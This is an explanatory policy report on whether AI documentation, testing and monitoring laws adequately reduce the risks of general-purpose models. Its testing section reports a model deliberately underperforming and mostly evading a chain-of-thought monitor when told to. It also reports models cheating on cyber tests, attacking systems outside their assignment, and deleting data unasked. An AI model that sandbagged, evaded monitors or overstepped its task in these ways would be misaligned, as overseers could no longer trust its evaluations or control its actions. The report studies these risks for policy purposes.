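# Do documentation, testing and monitoring duties adequately reduce the risks of general-purpose AI models?

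## General-purpose models, the duties placed on them, and what adequate would mean

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and businesses can build it into many different products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude, for example, can each draft a contract, write software and answer a question about a skin rash. The European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the companies behind such models, in varying combinations, to document them, test them, monitor them and report incidents. These laws mostly let the companies decide how much risk is acceptable. Whether the duties reduce the risks adequately depends on what each duty achieves in practice and on what "adequately" means.

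### How a model reaches its users

The legal term comes from the EU's AI Act of 2024 (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels), shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of products. Because generality is hard to measure, the European Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Some models that meet these criteria are excluded, and some that don't are included.

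The developer (EU law uses the word "provider") is the company that makes the model and makes it available. Some people use the model directly, through the developer's own app, but many more use it through another company's product. For example, a software firm, called a downstream developer, might pay for access to a model and build a tool that summarises patient records. A hospital that buys the tool is the deployer, and the nurse who reads the summaries is the user. The nurse may not know which model the tool runs on, and the developer may be unaware that the hospital exists. Developers of open-weight models know even less about who uses them, because anyone can download the files and run them without the developer's knowledge.

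A firm that builds on a general-purpose model often trains it a little further on its own data. As the Commission reads the law, this rarely makes the firm a developer in the legal sense, because the threshold is one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Even a firm that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes. Responsibility for the underlying model therefore nearly always stays with the company that first trained it.

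This arrangement did not fit the AI Act as the Commission first drafted it in 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by intended purpose. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for a list of high-risk ones such as recruitment and credit scoring, and required little of the rest. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so most of the burden would have fallen on whichever firm gave it one, and that firm usually cannot inspect or change the training. Schwab and colleagues argue that training fixes a model's capabilities, every product built on the model inherits them, and nobody can see them all from any one application. Their example is that whether a model can generate sexual imagery of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, regardless of where someone produces the material. The final Act kept the sorting by purpose for products and added a separate chapter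 for general-purpose models.

### The duties in the European Union

That chapter has two tiers. Article 53 binds all developers of general-purpose models, wherever they are based, if they put a model on the EU market. They must:

- keep technical documentation, covering matters such as the model's design, training process, data and energy use, and give it to the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises them) on request;
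- give downstream developers a separate set of information about what the model can and cannot do and how to integrate it;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the model's parameters and architecture and make no money from access. They must still have the copyright policy and the training summary.

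Article 55 adds duties for models that pose systemic risk, which in EU law means a large-scale risk arising from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the rough threshold for a general-purpose model. The 10^25 threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A developer whose model exceeds it must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The open-source exemption does not apply to models classified as posing systemic risk.

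Developers in the upper tier must evaluate the model, which means running structured tests of what it can do or tends to do. These include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from theft and misuse. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that evaluation should come before the model first reaches the market, and that assessment, mitigation and monitoring should continue throughout its life.

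These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026 and postponed other parts of it, but the law firm DLA Piper lists the general-purpose rules as still in place.

The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties, and the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025, supplies much of what is missing. The Commission and the member states have accepted the Code as an adequate way for developers to show that they comply. A developer that signs can still be fined, and one that doesn't sign has the same duties but must persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

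Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all developers. The third, on safety and security, applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that under this third chapter, the developer writes a safety framework, a plan for assessing severe risks and deciding what to do at set capability levels. It then identifies a given model's risks, analyses them using evaluations and other evidence, and may go ahead only if it decides they are acceptable. The criteria for that decision must include measurable tiers of risk, at least one of which the developer's models have not yet reached. The developer must also allow a safety margin for problems such as tests that don't reveal everything a model can do. The developer writes and justifies the criteria itself, and the Code sets no common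 level of risk above which every developer must stop.

### The duties in California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced models, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. Its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

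Those large developers must write and publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. When they release a model, they must publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can do this in a system card, the report on a model's tests, limits and safeguards that developers already tend to publish with it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models inside the company. All developers above the computing threshold, large or not, must report critical safety incidents. This category is narrow, since three of the four types of incident it covers require actual harm.

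SB 53 covers less ground than Article 55. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition includes only harm that arises in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it escapes the control of its developer or user. The statute imposes no general duty to give information to downstream developers and does not require any particular test. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the bill sets no particular standard for what developers disclose, so a company only has to say whether it deals with catastrophic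 risks and, if so, how. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It largely follows California's approach and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect the same day, but its requirements for a safety framework and a yearly independent audit begin on 1 January 2028.

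### Procedural duties and substantive rules

Nearly all the duties described so far are procedural. They legally require a process, such as documenting, testing or reporting, but set no fixed limit on the resulting risk. SB 53, for example, requires a developer to publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds and applies safeguards, but sets no minimum for either. A company that published a permissive framework, described it honestly and followed it would appear to comply with the law.

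A substantive rule instead requires or forbids a particular outcome. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate imagery of identifiable people without their consent. A company cannot defend itself by showing that it documented the problem carefully. However, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the ban covers both systems designed for this purpose and those in which such output is foreseeable and reproducible because reasonable safeguards are missing, so regulators will have to look at what the company did, not only at the output.

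Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty, so the state can enforce limits the company chose. But the company can also rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### How a duty could reduce harm

A document does not make anyone safer on its own. California's legislators wrote in the findings at the start of SB 53 that timely incident reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. Spelled out and extended to the other duties, their reasoning is a causal chain with five links.

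1. The duty produces information that would otherwise not exist or would stay hidden.
2. The information is true, and relevant to the risk.
3. It reaches someone with the power to do something about it.
4. That person or body acts.
5. Harm falls as a result.

Suppose a developer has to evaluate whether its model can help an amateur break into computer networks. This duty prevents break-ins only if all five links in a chain hold. The company must run the test (link 1), and the test must measure what the model can really do, including what a determined user could get out of it (link 2). The result must reach the executive who decides on release, or a regulator (link 3), who must then delay the release or order better safeguards (link 4). Finally, the safeguards must work, and attackers must not switch to another model (link 5). If each link had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier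 ones held, the whole chain would hold only about a third of the time. These odds are invented, but they show why good performance at one link, such as a thorough system card, is weak evidence that fewer networks will be broken into.

These duties can reduce risk without any action by public bodies. The developer sees its own test results first and can fix a flaw before any authority hears of it. The prospect of publication may also make a company more careful, which reduces harm even if nobody outside reads the report. Both effects depend heavily on what the developer wants and what its competitors are doing. The duties can also reduce risk by informing public bodies that then act, but the early evidence on this is not encouraging. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. Almost every body that evaluates models in these jurisdictions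 lacks the power to act on what it finds, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU places a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

These duties can also reduce risk much more slowly, by informing later legislation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way for lawmakers to avoid choosing between acting early, which may entrench bad rules, and waiting, which may leave people exposed. On this view, the law exists partly to generate evidence for better policy later. That is a reasonable aim, but a law could achieve it completely while preventing very little harm in the meantime.

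### Two meanings of "adequate"

Even if the chain holds at least some of the time, whether the duties are adequate depends on which of two meanings the word has. In the first, the duties are adequate if they reduce risk somewhat compared with having no such duties (R₁ < R₀). In the second, they are adequate if the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all safeguards and procedures have been applied, is low enough to accept (R₁ ≤ A). Here R₀ is the risk without the duties, R₁ is the risk with them, and A is the highest acceptable level.

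Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second, since a large reduction can still fall well short of A. Suppose general-purpose models bring a 1 in 100 chance each year of a disaster on the scale SB 53 describes, and the duties cut this to 1 in 200. Halving the risk would be a remarkable success for a disclosure law, but a yearly chance of 1 in 200 adds up to nearly 1 in 10 over twenty years, which many people would refuse to accept. Conversely, if the risk was tiny to begin with, the second claim could be true even if the duties achieved nothing.

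The two claims also need different evidence. A comparison is enough for the first, for instance between developers the law covers and developers it does not, or between the years before and after it took effect. The second needs an estimate of the absolute level of risk, including risk from flaws nobody has found. A count of problems caught and fixed supports the first claim but is weak evidence for the second, because it leaves out whatever the tests missed. The level of risk can also change. If more capable models doubled the underlying risk in the example, duties that still halved it would return the public's risk to 1 in 100.

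Someone then has to choose A, and the laws mostly don't set it. SB 53 specifies how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but not the probability at which the risk of it becomes unacceptable. Under the Code of Practice, each developer sets its own criteria and must justify them. Each company therefore judges its own models, while the public bears the combined risk from all of them. If ten developers each accepted an independent yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, the combined yearly risk would be about 1 in 100.

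Defenders of these duties may therefore be right that testing has caught dangerous flaws, and critics may also be right that a disaster remains possible. California's legislators were careful to say that they intended SB 53 "to create more transparency", and they added that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

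## Documentation: what developers must write down and who uses it

Much of the information that the duties produce is in documents that developers write for three audiences. The AI Office can ask for a technical file, downstream developers receive a shorter set of facts, and everyone else can read any system cards and safety frameworks the company publishes. The technical file contains the most detail about how a developer built its model, but very few people see it.

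### The technical file

The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The developer must describe the model's intended tasks, architecture, size and training method, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise for. It must also state where the training data came from, how it filtered the data, and how much computing power and energy the model used. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also describe its evaluations in detail, including the criteria, the results and any adversarial testing. The requirements for all models apply only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so one developer could comply with much less detail than another.

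Under the EU AI Act's *Article 53*, developers must keep their documentation up to date. The AI Office and national authorities can request it and must treat it as confidential. Developers that sign the Code of Practice fill in a standard form and keep the documentation for at least ten years after the model's release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

An official with the file can look for gaps between what the developer did and what it should have done. For example, if the file showed that the developer had left detailed papers on toxins in the training data, the official could ask how it tested whether the model would help someone make chemical weapons. But someone has to request the file first, and the file for a model below the systemic-risk tier may go unread for the whole ten years.

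Signatories with systemic-risk models send the AI Office more information, without waiting for a request. They send an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of finalising it, and a report on each model before releasing it. The report covers the risks they identified, their safeguards and any outside evaluations.

### What downstream developers receive

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the different set of facts that a business building on the model receives. The two lists overlap on most basic matters but differ on the information most useful for judging risk.

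| Information | Technical file | Downstream developers |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, permitted uses, licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Type, origin and filtering of training data | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum input size, relevant software versions | Not listed | Yes |
| Design choices and the reasons for them | Yes | Not listed |
| Computing power and energy use | Yes | Not listed |
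| Evaluation results | Yes, in detail for systemic-risk models | Not listed |

A firm that builds a tool to summarise patient records is entitled under Annex XII to know how long a record the model can take in, but the annex doesn't mention how often the model invents a diagnosis. Article 53 also requires the information to give downstream developers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to let them meet their own legal duties. A strict regulator could read that as requiring error rates, but the model's developer could equally reply that it had supplied every item on the list and that further detail was a trade secret, which the article also protects.

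The firm can use the information it receives to choose another model, restrict its own product or run its own tests. If it asks for more, signatories to the Code have promised to answer within 14 days unless they have a legitimate reason for delay. The hospital that buys the finished tool has no equivalent right under Article 53, which covers only businesses that integrate the model into a system.

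Such businesses often tell the public very little. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent AI agents, which are products that carry out multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or updating a sales database, with limited supervision. They looked for 45 facts about each agent in public sources up to the end of 2025, and asked the companies to correct the entries. They found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Of the 240 entries on safety, 135 were blank. The share of blank entries was highest for agents sold to businesses, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products.

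Nearly all these agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish system cards, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and the permissions the builder gives it. Only four of the 30 had a safety evaluation of the agent itself. HubSpot, which sells software for sales and marketing, had an outside firm try to break into its agent product but published neither the method nor the findings.

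A blank entry doesn't prove that nobody ran a test, and business customers may receive documents the public never sees. Still, Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to fill the gaps, and only four sent substantive comments. Nine of the agents had published capability scores, so the companies were willing to report some kinds of test.

### System cards and safety frameworks

A system card covers a single model, while a safety framework applies to all of a company's models. SB 53 requires developers to publish more than the Code does. Signatories to the Code publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only when needed to reduce risks.

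Anyone can read these documents, but most readers have no authority over the company. A customer can buy elsewhere, a journalist can write a story, and a researcher can check the company's conduct against its promises. That check works only if the promises stay the same or readers can see how they have changed.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tested whether someone who read only a company's own account of a revision to its safety framework, such as a changelog or announcement, would learn of each material change. Zhu compared, commitment by commitment, successive versions of the frameworks that twelve developers published after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. A change counted as material if it altered, for instance, a threshold, the consequence of crossing it, or how firmly the company had bound itself.

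Eight revisions came with such an account and went through the full comparison. A reader relying on these accounts would have missed 252 of 392 material changes (64%). This strict count includes changes where the company named the general topic but not what it had done. On the lenient count, the accounts left out 30% of the changes entirely. For example, Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that speed up research and development, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as its example. A later version dropped the number and referred only to substantial acceleration over historical rates. In its announcement, the company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

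On the strict count, companies' accounts also failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Counting the 173 commitments that companies added brings that share down to just under half.

The exact percentages should be treated with caution. Language models did most of the initial coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The 64% also excludes four revisions for which xAI published no account, and five for which Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit. Anthropic's marked-up copies show that the problem is easy to fix. SB 53 requires a justification and the Code requires a changelog, but a company can write both in general terms. Zhu proposes requiring developers to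 list every material change and its direction. The present duty has had no visible effect so far. Readers would have missed 60% of changes in the revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in those after it, but the difference could easily be chance because one group has only three revisions and the other five.

### How complete the public record is

Researchers have been measuring gaps in AI documentation for years, and much of the early work concerned model cards, short standard descriptions that developers post alongside a model. According to Zhu, Liang and colleagues studied 32,111 model cards in 2024 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that developers had filled them in unevenly.

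A developer can look more secretive than it is to a reader who doesn't have time to look beyond the model card. *ES-Trace* (2026) looked for 20 kinds of information about the ethical sourcing of models that write code. The model cards contained no evidence on 55% of the items, a share that fell to 34% after the researchers checked other documents, such as technical papers. Hugging Face's field for carbon emissions was empty on all 26 cards, even though technical papers contained evidence on emissions.

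The broadest measure of transparency is an annual index that scores large developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the sources of training data to protection for whistleblowers. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average score was 37 out of 100 in the first edition in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025. In the latest edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

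The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the decline in transparency. The researchers replaced many indicators and, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains, made several others harder to meet. They also added companies, including the two with the lowest scores. Even among companies scored in both years, part of the drop (2 points for Amazon, 14 for OpenAI, 29 for Meta) may come from the harder indicators. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

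Which items are missing matters more for judging risk than the average. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually published evaluations of their models' capabilities and dangers, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good score comes from training on the answers. Information about how people use the models, and with what effects, was among the scarcest. Companies that had signed the Code scored slightly higher than those that hadn't. That could be an effect of the Code, or more open companies may have been readier to sign.

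Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Leading developers monitor this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of harmful behaviour, and they consider this monitoring important. It fails if the text becomes unreadable or stops matching what the model is actually computing. In a narrower audit, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) chose five indicators of whether monitoring still works and checked the recent system cards and research of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for each.

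All three companies fully disclosed one indicator: how much better a monitor performs when it can read the reasoning than when it sees only the model's actions. All three made only partial disclosures on the other four:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and the relevant details of the model's architecture;
- how easily a person can follow the text;
- whether the text reflects the model's real reasoning;
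- how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor.

"Partial" typically meant that a company reported on only one method or area, published the result in a research paper rather than the system card, or gave a summary instead of the data. The companies also define and measure these things differently, so readers can't tell whose models are easiest to monitor. These are arguably the three leading developers, and they publish more about safety than most, so the audit probably shows close to the best current practice.

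### Who decides what is relevant

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that a longer list of required contents would not be enough to fix incomplete documents. The Code names the stages at which developers must disclose information but lets them decide what is relevant at each stage and how to describe it. A company can therefore comply while revealing little, and one that reveals a lot could choose to reveal less next time.

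Her main concern is value judgements that look like technical details. One example comes from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Developers test whether a model can do dangerous tasks, but they also train it to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal during the test could mean either that the model is unable to do the task or that it is able but unwilling. OpenAI counted refusals as successes at the task, which errs on the side of assuming that the model is dangerous.

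How refusals are counted can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. Its score is 70% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 57% if they are left out. If a company's threshold for extra safeguards were 50%, its treatment of refusals would decide whether the safeguards applied. OpenAI made the cautious choice and partly disclosed it. On Martino Lena's reading, the Code did not require the company to present this as a decision that somebody might contest.

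Her second example is OpenAI's decision to release Astra. OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor but deployed it anyway, treating the model's alignment (roughly, its disposition to behave as intended) as the main safeguard. Better science could measure the loss of monitorability more precisely, but couldn't settle how much loss is too much. In her third example, Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but it was free to decide either way.

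Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life where such judgements arise. Developers would have to state what they decided at each point and on what principle. Officials could then compare companies and question the outliers.

A defender of the Code could answer that it already requires developers to justify their criteria for acceptable risk, and that two of Martino Lena's three examples come from a public system card, so an outsider could already find and criticise those judgements. This is a fair point about OpenAI's card, but it is less reassuring about companies that publish less detailed ones. Martino Lena also objects that the Code leaves developers room to decide what counts as an adequate justification. Her proposal would make developers' choices easier to see and compare, but developers would still make them.

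A recent resignation raises a different doubt, about how companies work while they produce the documents. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that AI firms are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He wants AI companies to work as rigorously as nuclear plants. He blames the culture rather than a missing rule, and told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the "culture is broken". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

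Few people were better placed than Robinson to know how the reports related to the work behind them, though he is one former employee and others at OpenAI may see things differently. If he is right, a company can publish a long report for every launch and still be careless, because a duty to write the report doesn't give staff time to act on it. Writing the reports may still have had a side benefit, since someone had to learn enough about each launch to describe its risks, and that person could later object in public with some authority.

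### What readers have done with the documents

Supporters of documentation duties can accept most of these criticisms. They think a document is mainly useful later, when a regulator, court or researcher needs a record of what the company knew and promised.

Documentation plausibly helps regulators. A developer that had to write down its risk analysis before release can't easily invent one after an accident. California can penalise a company for breaking its safety framework only because the company has to have one. In the EU, enforcement powers are only a few months old, so there has been little time to see whether the files are useful. Regulators also need to keep old versions. Zhu points out that an auditor who works from the current text of a framework treats every unannounced change as the new baseline. The AI Office can compare versions because signatories send it each update.

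Documentation is harder to use in lawsuits. Someone injured by an AI product might use a framework to show that the company promised a safeguard and failed to provide it, but would need the version in force at the time. Zhu could not retrieve three versions known to have existed, and found nine cases in which a company had changed a file's text but kept the same label or web address. Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier texts of a separate compliance framework, so readers had only its own description of what had changed. The EU technical file would often be better evidence than these documents because it explains the design choices, but it is confidential, and an injured person would probably need a court's help to see it.

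The case for outside research is much better supported. Zhu's comparison, the agent index and the audit of reasoning disclosures all relied on published documents and could not have been done with confidential files alone. Such research has also changed what companies do, at least on disclosure. For the 2024 edition of the transparency index, the researchers asked developers to submit reports, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Some set up internal processes to do this. Wan and colleagues, who run the index, also say that the AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models drew on its first edition.

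It is harder to find a reader whose response to the documentation changed a decision about a model. The developer itself may be one. Wan and colleagues note that several companies said they needed safeguards to bring biological risks down to an acceptable level before release. The duties are meant to produce decisions like this, but the tests alone may have led to it, since the companies could have acted on the results without writing anything for outsiders.

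GPT-6 Astra is a clearer test of whether publishing information influences developers. OpenAI's system card reported a substantial drop in how well people could monitor the model's reasoning. Journalists covered this, and US Senator Chris Van Hollen pressed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the model and called for a risk assessment. OpenAI still released the model, and Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring.

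## Testing before release: what a passed test shows

Much of what developers document for regulators and the public comes from evaluations. The laws largely let developers choose their own tests and pass marks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains many of the company's choices, so Astra is a useful example to follow through the process.

### From a feared harm to a release decision

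A developer first decides which harms to look for. OpenAI's safety framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches the Critical level if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new one, or do all the work without people. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, so it gives biology priority and uses the biology tests as indicators for both. A model that was unusually good at chemical weapons alone might therefore get too low a rating.

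The next step is to build tasks that stand in for the harm, since nobody can safely test the harm itself. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices mainly lack laboratory skill, especially the kind that people learn by doing and rarely write down. In its four tests for the High level, a model therefore has to troubleshoot lab work. If something else holds novices back, such as obtaining materials, a high score is weaker evidence of risk than it appears. The tests for the Critical level are further from the real danger. In one, the model has to predict how viruses that infect bacteria will mutate during a 30-day experiment. OpenAI accepts that this task isn't directly relevant to weapons but believes it requires a similar understanding of biology.

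Some tasks measure the wrong thing. In a test that OpenAI has now retired, the model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI did not tell it that only one would, but some intermediate versions of the model inferred this from a label in the test's software. Astra scored 100% on a test of attacks on browser software, and OpenAI suspects that it remembered some old vulnerabilities from its training data. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, checked five models on cyber tests and found cheating by all five. AISI treats its counts as lower limits because its detector may have missed some cases. Leaks, memory and cheating mostly make a model look more capable than it is, which is the safer error when the ability is dangerous.

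Underestimating the model is worse than overestimating it, so the developer has to draw out everything it can do. OpenAI tries various prompts and tools, and still regards its scores as lower bounds, because further training, longer runs or better tools might raise them. For dangerous tasks at the Critical level, it tests a version that doesn't refuse. At the High level, it tested the ordinary Astra and counted refusals as successes. Martino Lena treats this choice as a value judgement, and it made a large difference to the scores.

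| Test for the High level | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published lab protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Unwritten lab knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols (156 questions) | 36% | 48% | 63% |

The choice determined one of the four results. On the 60-question test, the jump from 63% to 90% implies that Astra refused or only partly answered about 16 questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. That method would have given about 86%, which is also above the threshold, so the result depended mainly on not counting refusals as failures. If a company did count them as failures, training its models to refuse more would lower their scores and make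 them appear less dangerous.

A model that deliberately did badly on a test would be harder to catch than one that visibly refused to answer. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on 400 questions about dangerous subjects, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning detected fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes. The same monitor detected nearly all of the deliberate mistakes made by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are not evidence that Astra would underperform without being told to, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried.

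The developer then has to set a threshold for the score. For three of the four tests in the table, OpenAI used the score that about a fifth of experts would beat. For the virology test, the comparison group was 36 virologists. This is a sensible yardstick, but someone still has to judge whether a model that beats most virologists on written questions could get a novice through real lab work. The Critical thresholds have a weaker basis. OpenAI says they are difficult to set, and based most of them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. On one of these tests, Astra scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75, so a somewhat different threshold would not have changed the result. It might have done so on another test, where Astra scored 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60.

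OpenAI rated Astra's cyber capability Critical, but no single score determined that rating. OpenAI defines the Critical level partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Astra broke into a browser and an operating system in OpenAI's own lab tests. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A company that wanted a lower rating could have argued for one from Irregular's result.

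At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal report about the safeguards, and the company's leadership then decided that they were sufficient for a public launch.

### What a clean record can establish

Other tests ask how often a model misbehaves. Here statistics set a limit on what even a perfect result can show. If a model fails at a true rate p, the chance that n independent tests drawn at random from real use all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that the tests leave reasonably open is the one at which such luck would occur only 5% of the time:

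(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 3 in 10,000. If people sent the model a billion requests a day, this bound would allow up to 300,000 failures a day. The true number could be zero, but 10,000 tests are too few to tell. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion clean tests, equal to three days of requests. The seriousness of 300,000 failures would depend on what they were, since a rude reply and a usable recipe for a toxin would each count as one.

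OpenAI ran one test that roughly fits the 3/n rule. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, replayed the last step of each with Astra, and had an automated monitor grade the behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at that level, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model received a flag at level 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. By the 3/n rule, Astra's true rate of level-4 flags on such tasks is probably below 1 in 18,000.

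Even this good result is limited evidence of safety. The monitor may have missed something, and tasks from the same staff working on the same software aren't fully independent. Another model simulated the responses of Astra's tools. OpenAI's engineers also differ from the public, and the company says the exercise is more useful for assessing internal use than for measuring safety outside the company.

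In most safety tests, testers write the questions or collect hard ones instead of sampling real use, so the bound applies only to the kind of questions they would produce. Ten thousand variations on 100 scenarios may provide little more evidence than 100 tests, for which the bound is 3%. Someone who wants to misuse a model will keep looking for a question that works rather than ask at random, so a failure rate of one in a million is little reassurance if they can find that question.

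Test questions are often much harder than what people normally ask, so failures should be rarer in real use. OpenAI warns readers that the error rates on its hardest tests don't represent ordinary traffic. But this applies only to the kinds of failure that testers thought of, and a general-purpose model has far more uses than anyone can list.

Two similar tests of Astra produced very different results. After an incident during its own evaluations in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model stuck on a difficult hacking exercise would attack systems outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55% of runs and Astra in none. AISI then gave Astra a different set of simulated exercises, and it attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the figure fell to 2 of 500. OpenAI's result alone would have suggested that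 the problem was solved, but OpenAI published AISI's findings in the same system card and cautioned that its own zero proved little about other tasks.

### One try or sixteen

A model can also pass a test once and fail it the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The Google researchers wrote questions and kept those that at least one leading model got wrong at least once in four tries. They added close variants of each, then removed ambiguous groups and any group whose original question was solved by fewer than three out of four people. That left 544 questions in 136 groups of four.

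Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times in a row, or sixteen correct answers in total. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their estimated rate of getting all sixteen answers right averaged 86%, and the highest was 92%.

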